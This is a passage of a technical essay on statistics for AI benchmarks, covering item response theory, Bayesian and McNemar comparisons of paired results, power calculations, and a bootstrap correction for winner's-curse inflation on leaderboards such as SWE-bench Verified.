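A benchmark run on many AI systems produces a table with one row per system, one column per item, and a pass or fail in each cell. Analysts can treat this table as the observed data and compare statistical explanations of it. The AI systems then correspond to the sand, and the candidate models are measurement models that describe how abilities and item properties produce passes and fails.

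Researchers who design educational tests have developed a family of such models, known as item response theory. The simplest, the Rasch model, gives each system i an ability θᵢ and each item j a difficulty bⱼ. The system's chance of passing the item is σ(θᵢ − bⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

Richer models include more properties of the items. A discrimination parameter aⱼ describes how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. A guessing parameter cⱼ sets a minimum chance of passing, perhaps about 25% for a question with four options. Other models, including those in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), give each system several abilities, so one system can be better at mathematics and another at law.

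The table gives the number of free parameters for 20 systems and 100 items, which produce 2,000 results.

| Candidate | Chance that system i passes item j | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | pᵢ | 20 |
| Rasch | σ(θᵢ − bⱼ) | 119 |
| Two-parameter | σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)) | 218 |
| Three-parameter | cⱼ + (1 − cⱼ) σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)) | 318 |
| Two abilities | σ(aⱼ₁θᵢ₁ + aⱼ₂θᵢ₂ − dⱼ) | 334 |

The Rasch model has 20 abilities and 100 difficulties, but adding the same number to all of them changes no probability, so only 119 parameters are free. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) prevents this shift by setting the average difficulty to zero. The two-parameter model adds 100 discriminations, for a total of 220 parameters. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination also changes no probability, so 218 are free. A model with two abilities per LLM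 has 340 parameters, of which 334 are free after subtracting two for shifts and four for rescaling or mixing the abilities.

As with the groundwater models, the number of parameters is only a rough guide to complexity. If the prior allows the 100 discriminations to vary only slightly around one, the two-parameter model makes almost the same predictions as the Rasch model and receives almost no extra penalty.

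### Why the choice of measurement model affects the ranking

The Rasch model ranks systems in the same order as their scores if every system attempts every item. The two-parameter model may not, because it weights each passed item by its discrimination. Suppose three items have discriminations of 0.5, 0.5 and 2. A system that passes only the first two gets a total of 1, and a system that passes only the third gets 2, so the second system has the higher estimated ability despite passing fewer items. A model that gives each system two abilities may not produce a single ranking.

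These models already affect how people compare AI systems. The capability scores that Kaplan compared with perplexity come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into a single score per system, even if some systems have not taken every benchmark. A single score assumes that one ability is enough to summarize a system, and a comparison with a model of two or more abilities would test that assumption.

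The original question of justifiability analysis applies to these models almost unchanged. If the Rasch model ranks first among the candidates on data from 20 systems, the benchmark's items may have similar discriminations, or 20 systems may be too few to show the differences. Only the first explanation supports ranking systems by their plain scores.

### How much a score table can reveal

Adding data to a score table is less straightforward than adding pumping tests. Each new item adds difficulty, discrimination and guessing parameters, and with 20 systems there are only 20 results from which to estimate them. A longer benchmark improves the estimates of the systems' abilities, but learning much more about any one item requires more systems. Repeated runs help estimate the chance that a particular system passes a particular item, but they add no results from systems at other levels of ability.

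Twenty systems are too few to estimate an item's discrimination precisely. As a rough calculation, suppose that the systems' abilities are known exactly and have a standard deviation of 1, and that an item of medium difficulty has a discrimination of 1. The standard error of its estimated discrimination is then about 0.6 with 20 systems and about 0.26 with 100.

Detecting that discriminations vary is easier than estimating any one of them. If their standard deviation across items is 0.5, then with 100 items and 20 systems the variation would be detectable at about five standard errors. If it is 0.3, that falls to slightly under two. So 2,000 results could justify the two-parameter model for one benchmark but be inconclusive for another. Both figures are best cases, since in practice the analyst must estimate the systems' abilities from the same results.

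Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, compared the one-parameter (Rasch), two-parameter and three-parameter models on real AI results. They tested about 100 systems, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, on mathematics problems in 11 languages and multiple-choice questions in seven, which produced 53 score tables. In most tables, the fit improved with each added parameter. But a more flexible model usually fits better on the data used to estimate it, so the improvement does not show that the extra parameters were justified.

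They also used each model to select the half of the items that should be most informative, and checked whether scores on that half ranked the systems in the same order as the full benchmark. For this test they fitted the models to 80% of the systems and ranked the other 20%. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical.

| Items selected with | Mathematics problems | Multiple-choice questions |
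|---|---|---|
| One-parameter model | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Two-parameter model | 0.953 | 0.831 |
| Three-parameter model | 0.951 | 0.691 |
| Random choice | about 0.96 | about 0.7 |

For the multiple-choice questions, the most flexible model did no better than picking items at random. This may be because highly discriminating items are not a representative sample of the benchmark, so scores on them need not follow the overall score. That explanation is more likely than the tables being too small to estimate the model's parameters. When Dhar and colleagues fitted the richer models to two separate halves of the systems, the item parameters agreed well. The correlations were also low for the systems used in the fitting, at 0.764 for the three-parameter model. The perfect correlation for the one-parameter model is surprising, because it comes from only about 33 items per table.

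The experiment helps in choosing a shorter benchmark, but it does not establish which measurement model the data can support. A confusion matrix built from synthetic tables the same size as the real table would address that directly.

The matrix would take a lot of computing. Each of the five candidates must be evaluated on 1,000 synthetic tables from every candidate, which requires 25,000 estimates of evidence, and each estimate averages the likelihood over 20 to 334 parameters. The sandbox team could compute this average from random parameter sets because it had only 210 measurements. With 2,000 results, hardly any random set would come close to the observed table, so the analyst would need a sampling method that concentrates on plausible values.

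The most useful column for a leaderboard would be the one for tables generated with two abilities. If a one-ability model usually received most of the weight on those tables, then a high weight for that model on the real table would be little reason to rank the systems on a single scale.

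## Working the check for two AI systems

Comparing two AI systems takes far less computing than comparing measurement models, because the data reduce to d, the number of discordant items, and k, the number of those that system A wins. With 40 discordant items, k can take only 41 values, so an analyst can calculate the posterior weights for each value and average them exactly, without simulation.

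### From discordant items to posterior weights

The three candidates, "A is better", "no difference" and "B is better", differ only in the predicted share of discordant items that A gets right. If the analyst gives all three the same prior for how often the systems disagree, the weights depend only on how many discordant items each system gets right. A longer benchmark therefore helps only by producing more discordant items.

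If there is no difference, A wins each discordant item with probability 1/2, so

P(k | no difference) = C(d, k) / 2^d,

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of d.

"A is better" needs a prior for θ, the share of discordant items that A would win in the long run. Suppose that every value from 1/2 to 1 is equally likely. The prior then has a height of 2 over that range, and the evidence is

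P(k | A better) = 2 × C(d, k) × ∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(d − k) dθ, with θ running from 1/2 to 1.

If θ could take any value from 0 to 1, every k would be equally probable and would have evidence 1/(d + 1), as with the coin of unknown bias. Restricting θ to the upper half multiplies this by the posterior probability that θ exceeds 1/2 and divides it by the prior probability, which is 1/2. Heck, Wagenmakers and Morey (2014), in *Testing Order Constraints*, use the same relation for any upper limit on a success rate. Naming the right direction can therefore at most double the evidence. The posterior probability equals a sum of binomial probabilities, which gives

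P(k | A better) = 2/(d + 1) × P(Bin(d + 1, 1/2) ≤ k),

where Bin(d + 1, 1/2) is the number of heads in d + 1 tosses of a fair coin. For "B is better", replace k with d − k. The three candidates start with equal prior probabilities.

### The confusion matrix

To fill in A's entry in the column for "A is better", the analyst calculates A's weight for every k from 0 to d, multiplies each weight by the probability of that k when A is better, and adds up the results. The analyst calculates the other entries the same way. The table omits the column for "B is better" because it has the same entries as the column for "A is better", in reverse order.

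| Average weight of | 10 discordant, A better | 10 discordant, no difference | 40 discordant, A better | 40 discordant, no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| No difference | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| B better | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

With no data, every entry would be 0.33. All three candidates have the highest weight in their own column even with 10 discordant items, so all three are justifiable in the hydrologists' sense. This is a weak criterion, because a weight of 0.47 for "no difference" on its own data means the analyst would on average still think a difference slightly more likely than not.

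The figures for "A is better" also assume large leads. Under the uniform prior, A wins 75% of the discordant items on average, a lead of four points on a 500-item benchmark with 40 discordant items. The last column of the next table instead assumes that A wins exactly 60% of the discordant items in the long run, a lead of 1.6 points on the same benchmark.

| Discordant items | Average weight of "A better" on its own data | Average weight of "no difference" on its own data | Smallest split that puts "A better" first | Chance that "A better" ranks first if A's true share is 60% |
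|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 7 to 3 | 38% |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 13 to 7 | 42% |
| 40 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 25 to 15 | 44% |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 59 to 41 | 62% |
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 114 to 86 | 83% |

Going from 10 to 40 discordant items hardly improves the chance of recognizing the smaller lead. With 40 items, the average weights for a true share of 60% are 0.47 for "A is better", 0.47 for "no difference" and 0.07 for "B is better". The 0.77 in the matrix is correct for the leads the prior describes, but it is not reliable for an evaluator who cares about leads of one or two points.

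The number of discordant items is unknown until both systems have run. An evaluator can calculate the matrix in advance for a range of possible counts, or count the discordant items before looking at which system won each one. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of 45 scenarios about authorization for AI agents, does something similar for a significance test, listing the smallest imbalance that would be significant for each plausible number of discordant scenarios.

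### A two-point lead on 500 items

Suppose A passes 360 of 500 items (72%) and B passes 350 (70%). Only one system passes on 40 of the items, A on 25 and B on 15.

| Candidate | Evidence | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|
| A better | 0.0459 | 0.54 |
| No difference | 0.0366 | 0.43 |
| B better | 0.0029 | 0.03 |

"A is better" ranks first, but its Bayes factor over "no difference" is only 1.3, and a split of 24 to 16 would have put "no difference" first. B is unlikely to be better, since the evidence favours "A is better" over "B is better" by 16 to 1. The result therefore supports choosing A if both systems have the same price, but it gives much weaker support for paying to switch from B to A, because "no difference" fits the data almost as well as "A is better".

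The weights also depend on how often the systems disagree. The table adds the two splits used earlier to illustrate paired standard errors.

| Split of discordant items | Weight of "A better" | Weight of "no difference" | Weight of "B better" | Exact McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 5 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 25 to 15 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 57 to 47 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.38 |

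An outsider cannot calculate the weights from the published scores, so benchmark developers would need to release the results for each item, or at least the two discordant counts for each pair of systems.

### McNemar's test

The last column comes from McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired passes and fails. It also ignores the items on which the systems agree. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) is a recent example of its use on AI systems. The exact version takes the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction:

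p = 2 × P(Bin(d, 1/2) ≤ the smaller count), or 1 if that is larger than 1.

For a 25 to 15 split, the exact p-value is 0.154. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that the exact test is too cautious. Across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference, its false positive rate averaged 2.0%, below the nominal 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false positive rate averaged 3.5% and did not exceed 5% in any scenario. In the example, the mid-p value is 0.154 − 0.037 = 0.117, so the choice of version does not change the conclusion.

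A p-value and a posterior weight measure different things, and neither can be inferred from the other. With 40 discordant items, the narrowest significant split is 27 to 13, with an exact p-value of 0.038. The Bayes factor for "A is better" over "no difference" is then 4.4, well below the 20 to 1 that people sometimes infer from a 5% significance level. With very few discordant items, the Bayesian result can favor A more strongly than the p-value suggests. If A wins all five discordant items, the exact p-value is 0.06, and no result with so few items could be significant, but the weight of "A is better" is 0.90. The weight is high because, under the uniform prior, it is quite plausible that A would win nearly every discordant item.

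### How the prior changes the answer

In the worked example, the Bayes factor for "A is better" over "no difference" depends on what "better" means.

| Prior for A's share of wins if A is better | Bayes factor for a 25 to 15 split |
|---|---|
| Exactly 60% | 3.4 |
| Uniform from 50% to 70% | 2.7 |
| Highest at 50%, falling in a straight line to zero at 100% | 1.9 |
| Uniform from 50% to 100% | 1.3 |
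| Exactly 90% | 0.00008 |

With a single value for A's share, there is nothing to average over, so the Bayes factor is a plain likelihood ratio, as *Efficiency in sequential testing* points out. The largest possible ratio is 3.5, reached when that value equals the observed share of 62.5%. No prior can therefore turn this split into strong evidence that A is better. This limit is worth reporting with the result because it does not depend on the choice of prior.

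Researchers in other fields have met the same problem. *Evidence against the Detectability of a Hippocampal Place Code*, a brain-imaging study, used a uniform prior from chance to perfect accuracy, but also tried priors concentrated near chance because the uniform prior can seem to favour the hypothesis of no effect. *A Review of Bayesian Hypothesis Testing and Its Practical Implementations* describes binomial data for which three standard priors gave similar estimates of the success rate but Bayes factors of 0.09, 0.6 and 0.91. The 0.09 came from a prior that does not integrate to a finite total. Such priors are unsuitable for Bayes factors because their scale is arbitrary.

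A narrower definition of "better" raises the observed weight for "A is better" but lowers the average weights in the matrix that hypotheses get on their own data. If "better" means winning exactly 60%, and "B is better" is its mirror image, the 25 to 15 split gives weights of 0.76 for "A is better", 0.23 for "no difference" and 0.01 for "B is better". But at 40 discordant items, the average weight on a hypothesis's own data falls from 0.77 to 0.62 for "A is better" and from 0.61 to 0.41 for "no difference". *What's in a Name*, a psychology paper on people's liking for the letters of their own name, explains that the more alike two hypotheses are, the harder it is for data to favour one of them. Reporting the matrix next to the weights guards against an analyst choosing a prior because it gives the most impressive Bayes factor.

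The result also depends on the candidates' prior probabilities. Giving each candidate one third puts two thirds of the probability on some difference. If "no difference" gets one half and each direction gets a quarter, the same data give weights of 0.38 for A being better, 0.60 for "no difference" and 0.02 for B being better, so "no difference" ranks first. If the analyst rules out an exact tie, the probability that A is better rises to 0.94. *How to quantify the evidence for the absence of a correlation* describes the separate prior probability for "no difference" as the fundamental distinction between Bayes factors and intervals. Including that probability can be a drawback when comparing AI systems, because exact ties are so rare.

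Machine-learning researchers have proposed replacing the exact tie with a range of differences too small to matter. In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) use two classifiers' results on several data sets to calculate the probability that they are practically equivalent. *Time for a change* (2016) shows how this can change a conclusion. In one comparison, one classifier had a probability close to 1 of being better, but only a 0.90 probability of being better by enough to matter.

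Suppose that gaps below one point do not matter in the worked example. With a flat prior for the gap and a normal approximation, the probability is about 0.79 that A is better by more than a point, 0.20 that the two are practically equivalent, and 0.01 that B is better by more than a point. These probabilities are more useful to most leaderboard users than the weights for an exact tie, because users can choose how large a gap matters.

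### Reading the matrix and the weights together

Comparing a candidate's observed weight with its average weight on its own data requires a cut-off. The rule below counts a weight of at least 0.75 as strong, which means odds of at least 3 to 1 in favor of that candidate over all the others combined. This cut-off is a convention, and a higher one is better when more is at stake.

| Average weight on the candidate's own data | Observed weight | Interpretation |
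|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | The data support the candidate, and the benchmark was large enough to expect this if the candidate is right. |
| Strong | Weak | Differences typical of the prior would usually have shown up. Either another candidate is right, or the true difference is smaller than the prior assumed. |
| Weak | Strong | The result was unusually one-sided for so few items. The support is real but depends heavily on the prior, so try others. |
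| Weak | Weak | The benchmark is too small to decide, and the ranking should not count for or against the candidate. |

A 9 to 1 split of ten discordant items is a strong result from a weak matrix. The matrix describes what to expect before seeing the result, and with so few items "A is better" receives an average posterior weight of only 0.65. This split gives it 0.94. The posterior weight already accounts for the number of items, so the benchmark's small size is not a reason to dismiss the result.

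The 25 to 15 split has a strong average, 0.77, and a weak observed weight, 0.54. A could still be better, because weights vary widely around the average. If A is better by an amount drawn from the uniform prior, its weight will be 0.54 or lower 27% of the time. If A's true share of wins is 60%, this will happen 68% of the time, so a small but real lead usually produces a weight this low. To separate a small lead from none, the evaluator needs a matrix built from small leads, and that matrix will usually be weak too.

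A high weight for "no difference" needs the same caution. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares two configurations on 200 questions about long videos. They disagreed on 35 questions, and one was right on 18 of these and the other on 17. The weight of "no difference" is 0.70, a little above its average on data generated by the "no difference" model itself. But the 95% interval for the accuracy gap runs from about −5 to +6 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a lead that many users would care about.

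### What an interval and a power calculation already show

An evaluator could reach most of these conclusions without a confusion matrix. In the worked example, the standard error of the paired difference is 1.26 points, so the 95% interval for A's lead runs from −0.5 to 4.5 points, which includes both zero and twice the observed lead.

A power calculation gives the chance that a test will detect a true difference of a given size. For paired data it depends on r, the share of items that are discordant. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* gives the smallest detectable gap on n items as

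2.80 × √(r/n).

With 35 discordant items out of 200, this is 8.3 points. For the worked example, with 40 out of 500, it is 3.5 points, well above the observed lead of 2. Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* turns the calculation around and gives the number of items needed to detect a true gap δ:

n = (1.96√r + 0.84√(r − δ²))² / δ².

Detecting a two-point gap between systems that disagree on 8% of items takes about 1,570 items. The example has 500, which gives only about a 35% chance of detecting the gap.

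The formula also shows how much pairing reduces the number of items needed. By Sabr Research's figures, distinguishing a score of 80% from one of 82% takes 6,039 items if the analysis ignores pairing. With pairing, it takes 4,904 items if the systems agree on 75% of them and 1,372 if they agree on 93%.

Such calculations are easy to get wrong. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined five common tools on a problem that needs about 1,028 items. With three of them, a natural-looking shortcut gives half that number. The tools work as intended, but the user applies the correction for pairing to the variance of one system's score instead of the variance of the difference. The paper also notes that published work on AI systems rarely uses paired corrections.

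The matrix adds to an interval and a power calculation by showing how much support "no difference" could receive if it were true, which a test cannot show. It also works for comparisons that have no standard test or interval, such as those between the measurement models for a whole score table. But it needs priors, and two evaluators may not agree on them. For two systems and one benchmark, the interval and the smallest detectable gap should come first, and evaluators who want to claim that the systems are equally good can add the matrix.

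### Intervals for small benchmarks

The normal approximation behind that interval is adequate with 40 discordant items but not with a handful. Bowyer and colleagues tested alternatives by simulating benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items with known accuracies and counting how often each kind of interval contained the true value. The bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed results, did as badly as the normal formula on small benchmarks. The Wilson interval, which adjusts the formula for small samples, did well for a single system, as did a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. For a system that passes 20 of 20 items, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%, and the Bayesian one from 84% to 99.9%.

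One simulation study of two systems with correlated results on the same items found that every non-Bayesian interval it tested contained the true difference too rarely when there were few items. The study recommends a Bayesian interval that estimates the correlation along with the two accuracies. A simpler Bayesian interval that ignores the pairing of results by item is a reasonable substitute, though it is usually wider than necessary.

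Their main experiments somewhat favour the Bayesian intervals, because the simulated accuracies come from the same prior that the intervals assume. When the priors match, an exact Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average by construction. When they tested mismatched priors, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the normal formula. The confusion matrix has the same advantage, so evaluators should also test it with data from a different prior.

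More attempts at the same items can also narrow an interval, but small gaps still take many attempts to detect. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, simulated eleven AI systems as sets of biased coins, each answering 30 questions up to 80 times. Two of them had true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1%. After 80 attempts at every question, or 2,400 answers per system, the better one came out ahead in 83.7% of simulations. Reaching about 95% took 199 attempts per question, or nearly 6,000 answers per system. These figures cover only the variation between attempts at a fixed set of questions, and a new set of questions would add more variation.

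Hariri and colleagues propose that leaderboards not declare a winner when two systems' intervals overlap. This rule is safe but stricter than it looks. If the systems have equal standard errors and independent results, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the systems reaches 2.8 standard errors of the difference, compared with the usual threshold of 1.96. Elsewhere in the paper, they compare the gap directly with its standard error, which is the better method.

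### Design analysis and model recovery in psychology

Psychologists use the same idea to plan experiments. *Bayes factor design analysis* (2018) introduced the method of that name, and *A tutorial on Bayes Factor Design Analysis using an informed prior* (Stefan, Gronau and colleagues, 2019) explains the steps. The researcher simulates many experiments of a given size, first with an effect and then without one, and calculates the Bayes factor for each. The resulting distribution shows how often the evidence will be strong, inconclusive, or strong but misleading. An evaluator can learn more from this distribution than from a confusion matrix, which keeps only the averages.

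The calculation is again exact for 40 discordant items and the uniform prior. A Bayes factor of 10 or more counts here as strong evidence. If A is better, the evidence for A over "no difference" will be strong 59% of the time. If there is no difference, the evidence will wrongly be strong for A or for B 0.6% of the time. Forty discordant items cannot give strong evidence for "no difference", because even a 20 to 20 split favours it over a difference of unknown direction by only 5.1 to 1. An even split would need about 156 discordant items to reach 10 to 1.

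Stefan and colleagues found the same imbalance in comparisons of two groups of people. When there was no effect, a study with 20 people per group and a standard prior had a 0.6% chance of finding strong evidence for that. To have an 80% chance of a Bayes factor above 5, a researcher needed 33 people per group for a large effect, 185 for a moderate one, and 340 if there was no effect. Small but nonzero effects, like the differences between close neighbours on a leaderboard, needed the most people because the evidence kept shifting between the two hypotheses.

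Design analysis also separates two priors that the hydrologists' method treats as one. The design prior generates the simulated data, and the analysis prior goes into the Bayes factor. An evaluator can therefore keep a broad analysis prior but generate data from the leads that matter in practice, as in the column for a true share of 60% above. This is the most useful change to the matrix for benchmarks, and it rarely requires much computing. For normally distributed estimates, *Closed-Form Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors* (2024) gives formulas that replace the simulation.

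Model recovery, used by researchers who fit mathematical models to people's choices, is even closer to justifiability analysis, but it counts how often each model fits best instead of averaging posterior weights. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* recommends doing this before trusting any comparison. It also warns that the resulting confusion matrix gives the probability that a model fits best if it generated the data, whereas a researcher with real data wants the probability that a model generated the data if it fits best. In the paper's example, one model always fit best on data it had generated, but when it fit best, there was only a 54% chance that it had generated the data. Another fit best on its own data only 30% of the time, but when it fit best, there was a 97% chance that it had generated the data.

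In the two-system comparison, with 40 discordant items and equal prior probabilities, "no difference" ranks first on 85% of the datasets it generates, and "A is better" ranks first on 78% of its own. But a first-place ranking is right 90% of the time for "A is better" and only 66% of the time for "no difference", because a small real lead for either system often produces data that look like a tie.

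The outcome of a recovery test depends on which parameter values the researcher simulates. *Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* compared seven models of learning using 49,000 fits. It discarded simulated parameter values close to zero because they would have made a complex model behave like a simpler one. *Time-resolved dynamic computational modeling of human EEG recordings* instead chose values at which its models made very similar predictions, so that the test would be conservative. The conservative choice is right for benchmarks, because discarding small leads would make the matrix look stronger by removing the cases that evaluators most need to decide.

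## Checking a whole leaderboard

The three-candidate comparison does not extend directly to a leaderboard, because there are too many possible orders to calculate the evidence for each one. If ties count, two AI systems can finish in three orders (A ahead, B ahead, or tied), three systems in 13, and ten systems in about 102 million. In February 2026 the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, listed 173 systems, which could finish in more than 10³¹³ orders even without ties.

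An analyst could instead compare the systems two at a time, but 173 systems make 14,878 pairs. If all the systems were equally good, a significance test with a 5% false positive rate would find a difference in about 740 pairs. The results may also fail to form a ranking, because "no difference" can be the best-supported result for A against B and for B against C even when A clearly beats C.

### The best of several equal systems

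Leaderboard scores reflect luck as well as ability, so the highest score tends to overstate what the system can do. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions for oil leases in which the highest bidder had usually overestimated the amount of oil.

The table shows the size of the effect when every system has a true accuracy of 70% and the benchmark has 500 items. In the second column, the systems' results are independent. Real systems tend to pass and fail the same items, so the last two columns include enough overlap that the standard error of a paired difference equals that of a single score, which Wang found to be typical.

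| Equal systems | Average top score, independent results | Average top score, overlapping results | Average lead over second place, overlapping results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.2% | 70.8% | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 72.4% | 71.7% | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 73.2% | 72.2% | 0.8 points |
| 20 | 73.8% | 72.7% | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 75.1% | 73.6% | 0.5 points |

As more systems enter, the winner's score rises and its lead shrinks, although no system is better than any other.

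Choosing the pair after seeing the scores also distorts the pairwise check. The best of ten equally good systems beats the worst by 2.2 standard errors on average, which would usually count as significant. A joint Bayesian analysis of all ten systems could correct for this by pulling extreme scores towards the average, but the pairwise check includes only two systems at a time.

### Resampling fewer items than the benchmark has

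In *SOTA or Luck?* (November 2026), Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues developed a correction for the winner's curse on AI leaderboards. It estimates how much luck contributes to the score at each position and how easily the order could have been different.

The method is a form of the bootstrap, which treats the benchmark's items as a stand-in for the population they came from. The analyst draws items at random, allowing repeats, and ranks the systems again on the drawn items. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the ranking varies with the choice of items. Each drawn item includes every system's result, so the new rankings reflect the overlap between the systems' results.

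An ordinary bootstrap draws as many items as the benchmark has, which works badly for rankings when systems are nearly tied. Suppose A and B are equally good, but A leads by one point on 500 items through luck. Every resample is drawn from results that include this lead, so with the typical overlap described above, A would finish ahead in about 69% of resamples rather than the correct 50%. Drawing fewer items adds noise to each resample, so the accidental lead matters less. A's share falls to about 64% with 268 items and 56% with 41.

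Drawing too few items also hides real differences. In one simulation by Xu and colleagues, two systems had true accuracies of 50% and 60%. The better system received on average 97% of the first places with 268 items per resample, but only 81% with 41. The team chose to draw N^0.9 items from a benchmark of N items, which is 268 when N is 500 and 33 when N is 50.

The correction for position k is

√(m/N) × average of (resample score − original score),

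where m is the number of items in each resample, and the average is over the systems that finish in position k in the resamples. On SWE-bench Verified, the system that comes first in a resample scores about 1.5 points higher there than on the full benchmark. Multiplying by √(268/500), or 0.73, converts this to the noise level of the full benchmark and gives a correction of 1.12 points for first place.

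The researchers prove that the correction removes the main part of the inflation as benchmarks grow, if the systems fall into groups of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between the groups. They describe exact equality as an idealization. Real leaderboards have many small gaps, so the case for the method depends more on its test results.

### The leaders of SWE-bench Verified

The team applied the method to a snapshot of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard dated 27 February 2026, which predates the leading systems of late 2026. Two systems shared first place at 79.2%, both built on Claude 4.5 Opus with different software around it. Because they were tied, the researchers averaged the corrections for first and second place and subtracted the result, 0.9 points, to get an adjusted score of 78.3%. The third system solved two fewer problems and scored 78.8%, or 78.2% after correction.

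The resamples also produce a rank probability matrix, which gives the share of resamples in which each system finished in each position. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and the third system in 26.4%. The team used this matrix to calculate an 80% rank interval for each system, cutting off at most 10% of its resampled ranks at each end. Both leaders' intervals ran from 1st to 6th, and the third system's from 1st to 7th. The two systems tied for 9th place could plausibly rank from 5th to 21st.

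Starting from the top of the leaderboard, the procedure adds systems to a tier as long as all their intervals share at least one rank. The top tier had 13 systems, whose intervals all included 6th place, and the full leaderboard had 15 tiers. Wider intervals enlarge the top tier to 15 systems at 90%, 24 at the usual 95% and 29 at 99%.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025. The median rise was 0.8 points, or four problems. Seven of the rises were smaller than 0.9 points, the amount by which the later leaders' scores were inflated. This comparison is rough because each previous record was also the best of many scores, so it was probably inflated too.

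Xu and colleagues say that developers claiming a new record should lead by more than the estimated inflation and check whether the tiers separate the new leader from its rivals. The second condition is essential. Suppose a new system, A, leads by 1.2 points on 500 items, winning 23 of the 40 discordant items. Its lead exceeds the estimated inflation of 0.9 points, but under the uniform prior used earlier for two systems, "no difference" would have a weight of 0.62 and "A is better" only 0.31.

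The same pattern appears on many of the 14 benchmarks the team examined. The correction to the top score exceeded one point on 7, and the top tier included more than one system on 12.

| Benchmark | Items | Systems | Top score | Corrected top score | Systems in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3% | 43.4% | 4 |
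| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| Tau2, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |

The correction accounts only for luck in which items a benchmark includes. Variation between runs, leaked test items, selective reporting and grading faults can also distort the scores.

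### How well the correction works

To test the correction on real results, the team randomly split each benchmark's items in half 200 times, each time ranking the systems on one half and rescoring them on the other. Averaged across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was 2.38 points too high before correction and 0.73 points off after it. For positions two to five, the correction removed about half of the error.

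The correction worked less well on individual benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the average error in the winner's score from 1.96 points to 0.18, but the second-place score went from 0.66 points too high to 0.72 points too low. On LiveBench's instruction-following items, the winner's corrected score was still 3.2 points too high.

In a second test, the researchers simulated 100 leaderboards resembling SWE-bench Verified, so they knew every system's true accuracy. They compared four corrections for the winner's score. The typical error in the table is the root mean square error, which includes variation between leaderboards.

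| Method | Average error remaining | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| Bootstrap with fewer items | 0.21 points | 1.55 points |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 points | 1.62 points |
| Repeated splitting into halves | 0.06 points | 1.64 points |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 points | 1.75 points |

Empirical Bayes pulls each score towards the average of all the systems, by an amount estimated from how widely the scores vary. It did little here, probably because the 173 systems differ so much overall that the method treats a high score as mostly real, even when the leaders are close together. All four methods correct for an average tendency, but the typical errors show that any particular winner's corrected score can still easily be a point and a half off.

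The correction also depends on how many items each resample contains. For first place on SWE-bench Verified, it rises from 1.12 points with the team's choice of 268 items to 1.91 with 12. Smaller resamples gave larger corrections on every other benchmark too, so the published figures are at the low end. In simulations with closely spaced systems, resample size made little difference to overall accuracy. But when the leader is well ahead, small resamples overcorrect, and even the team's choice can do so. In the simulation with true accuracies of 50% and 60%, the winner's real inflation was under 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18.

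### How many items a leaderboard needs

If the leaders are about equally good, the inflation of the top score is roughly δ/√N, where δ depends on how many systems are close to the top and how much their results overlap. To keep the inflation below ε points, a benchmark needs

N ≥ (δ/ε)² items.

The first-place correction of 1.12 points on 500 items gives δ ≈ 25.1 for SWE-bench Verified.

| Largest acceptable inflation | Items needed |
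|---|---|
| 2 points | 158 |
| 1 point | 631 |
| 0.5 points | 2,522 |
| 0.25 points | 10,086 |
| 0.1 points | 63,035 |

Halving the inflation takes four times as many items. If the leaders differ slightly, a longer benchmark will start to separate them and the inflation will fall faster than this, so the larger figures are probably too high.

A benchmark that meets this target may still be too small to rank the leaders. Keeping the inflation under one point takes 631 items, but detecting a two-point gap between two systems that disagree on 8% of items takes about 1,570, according to the power calculation. A designer who wants to know which system is best should therefore choose the number of items based on the smallest gap that matters, and use the inflation rule to judge how far to trust the winner's score.

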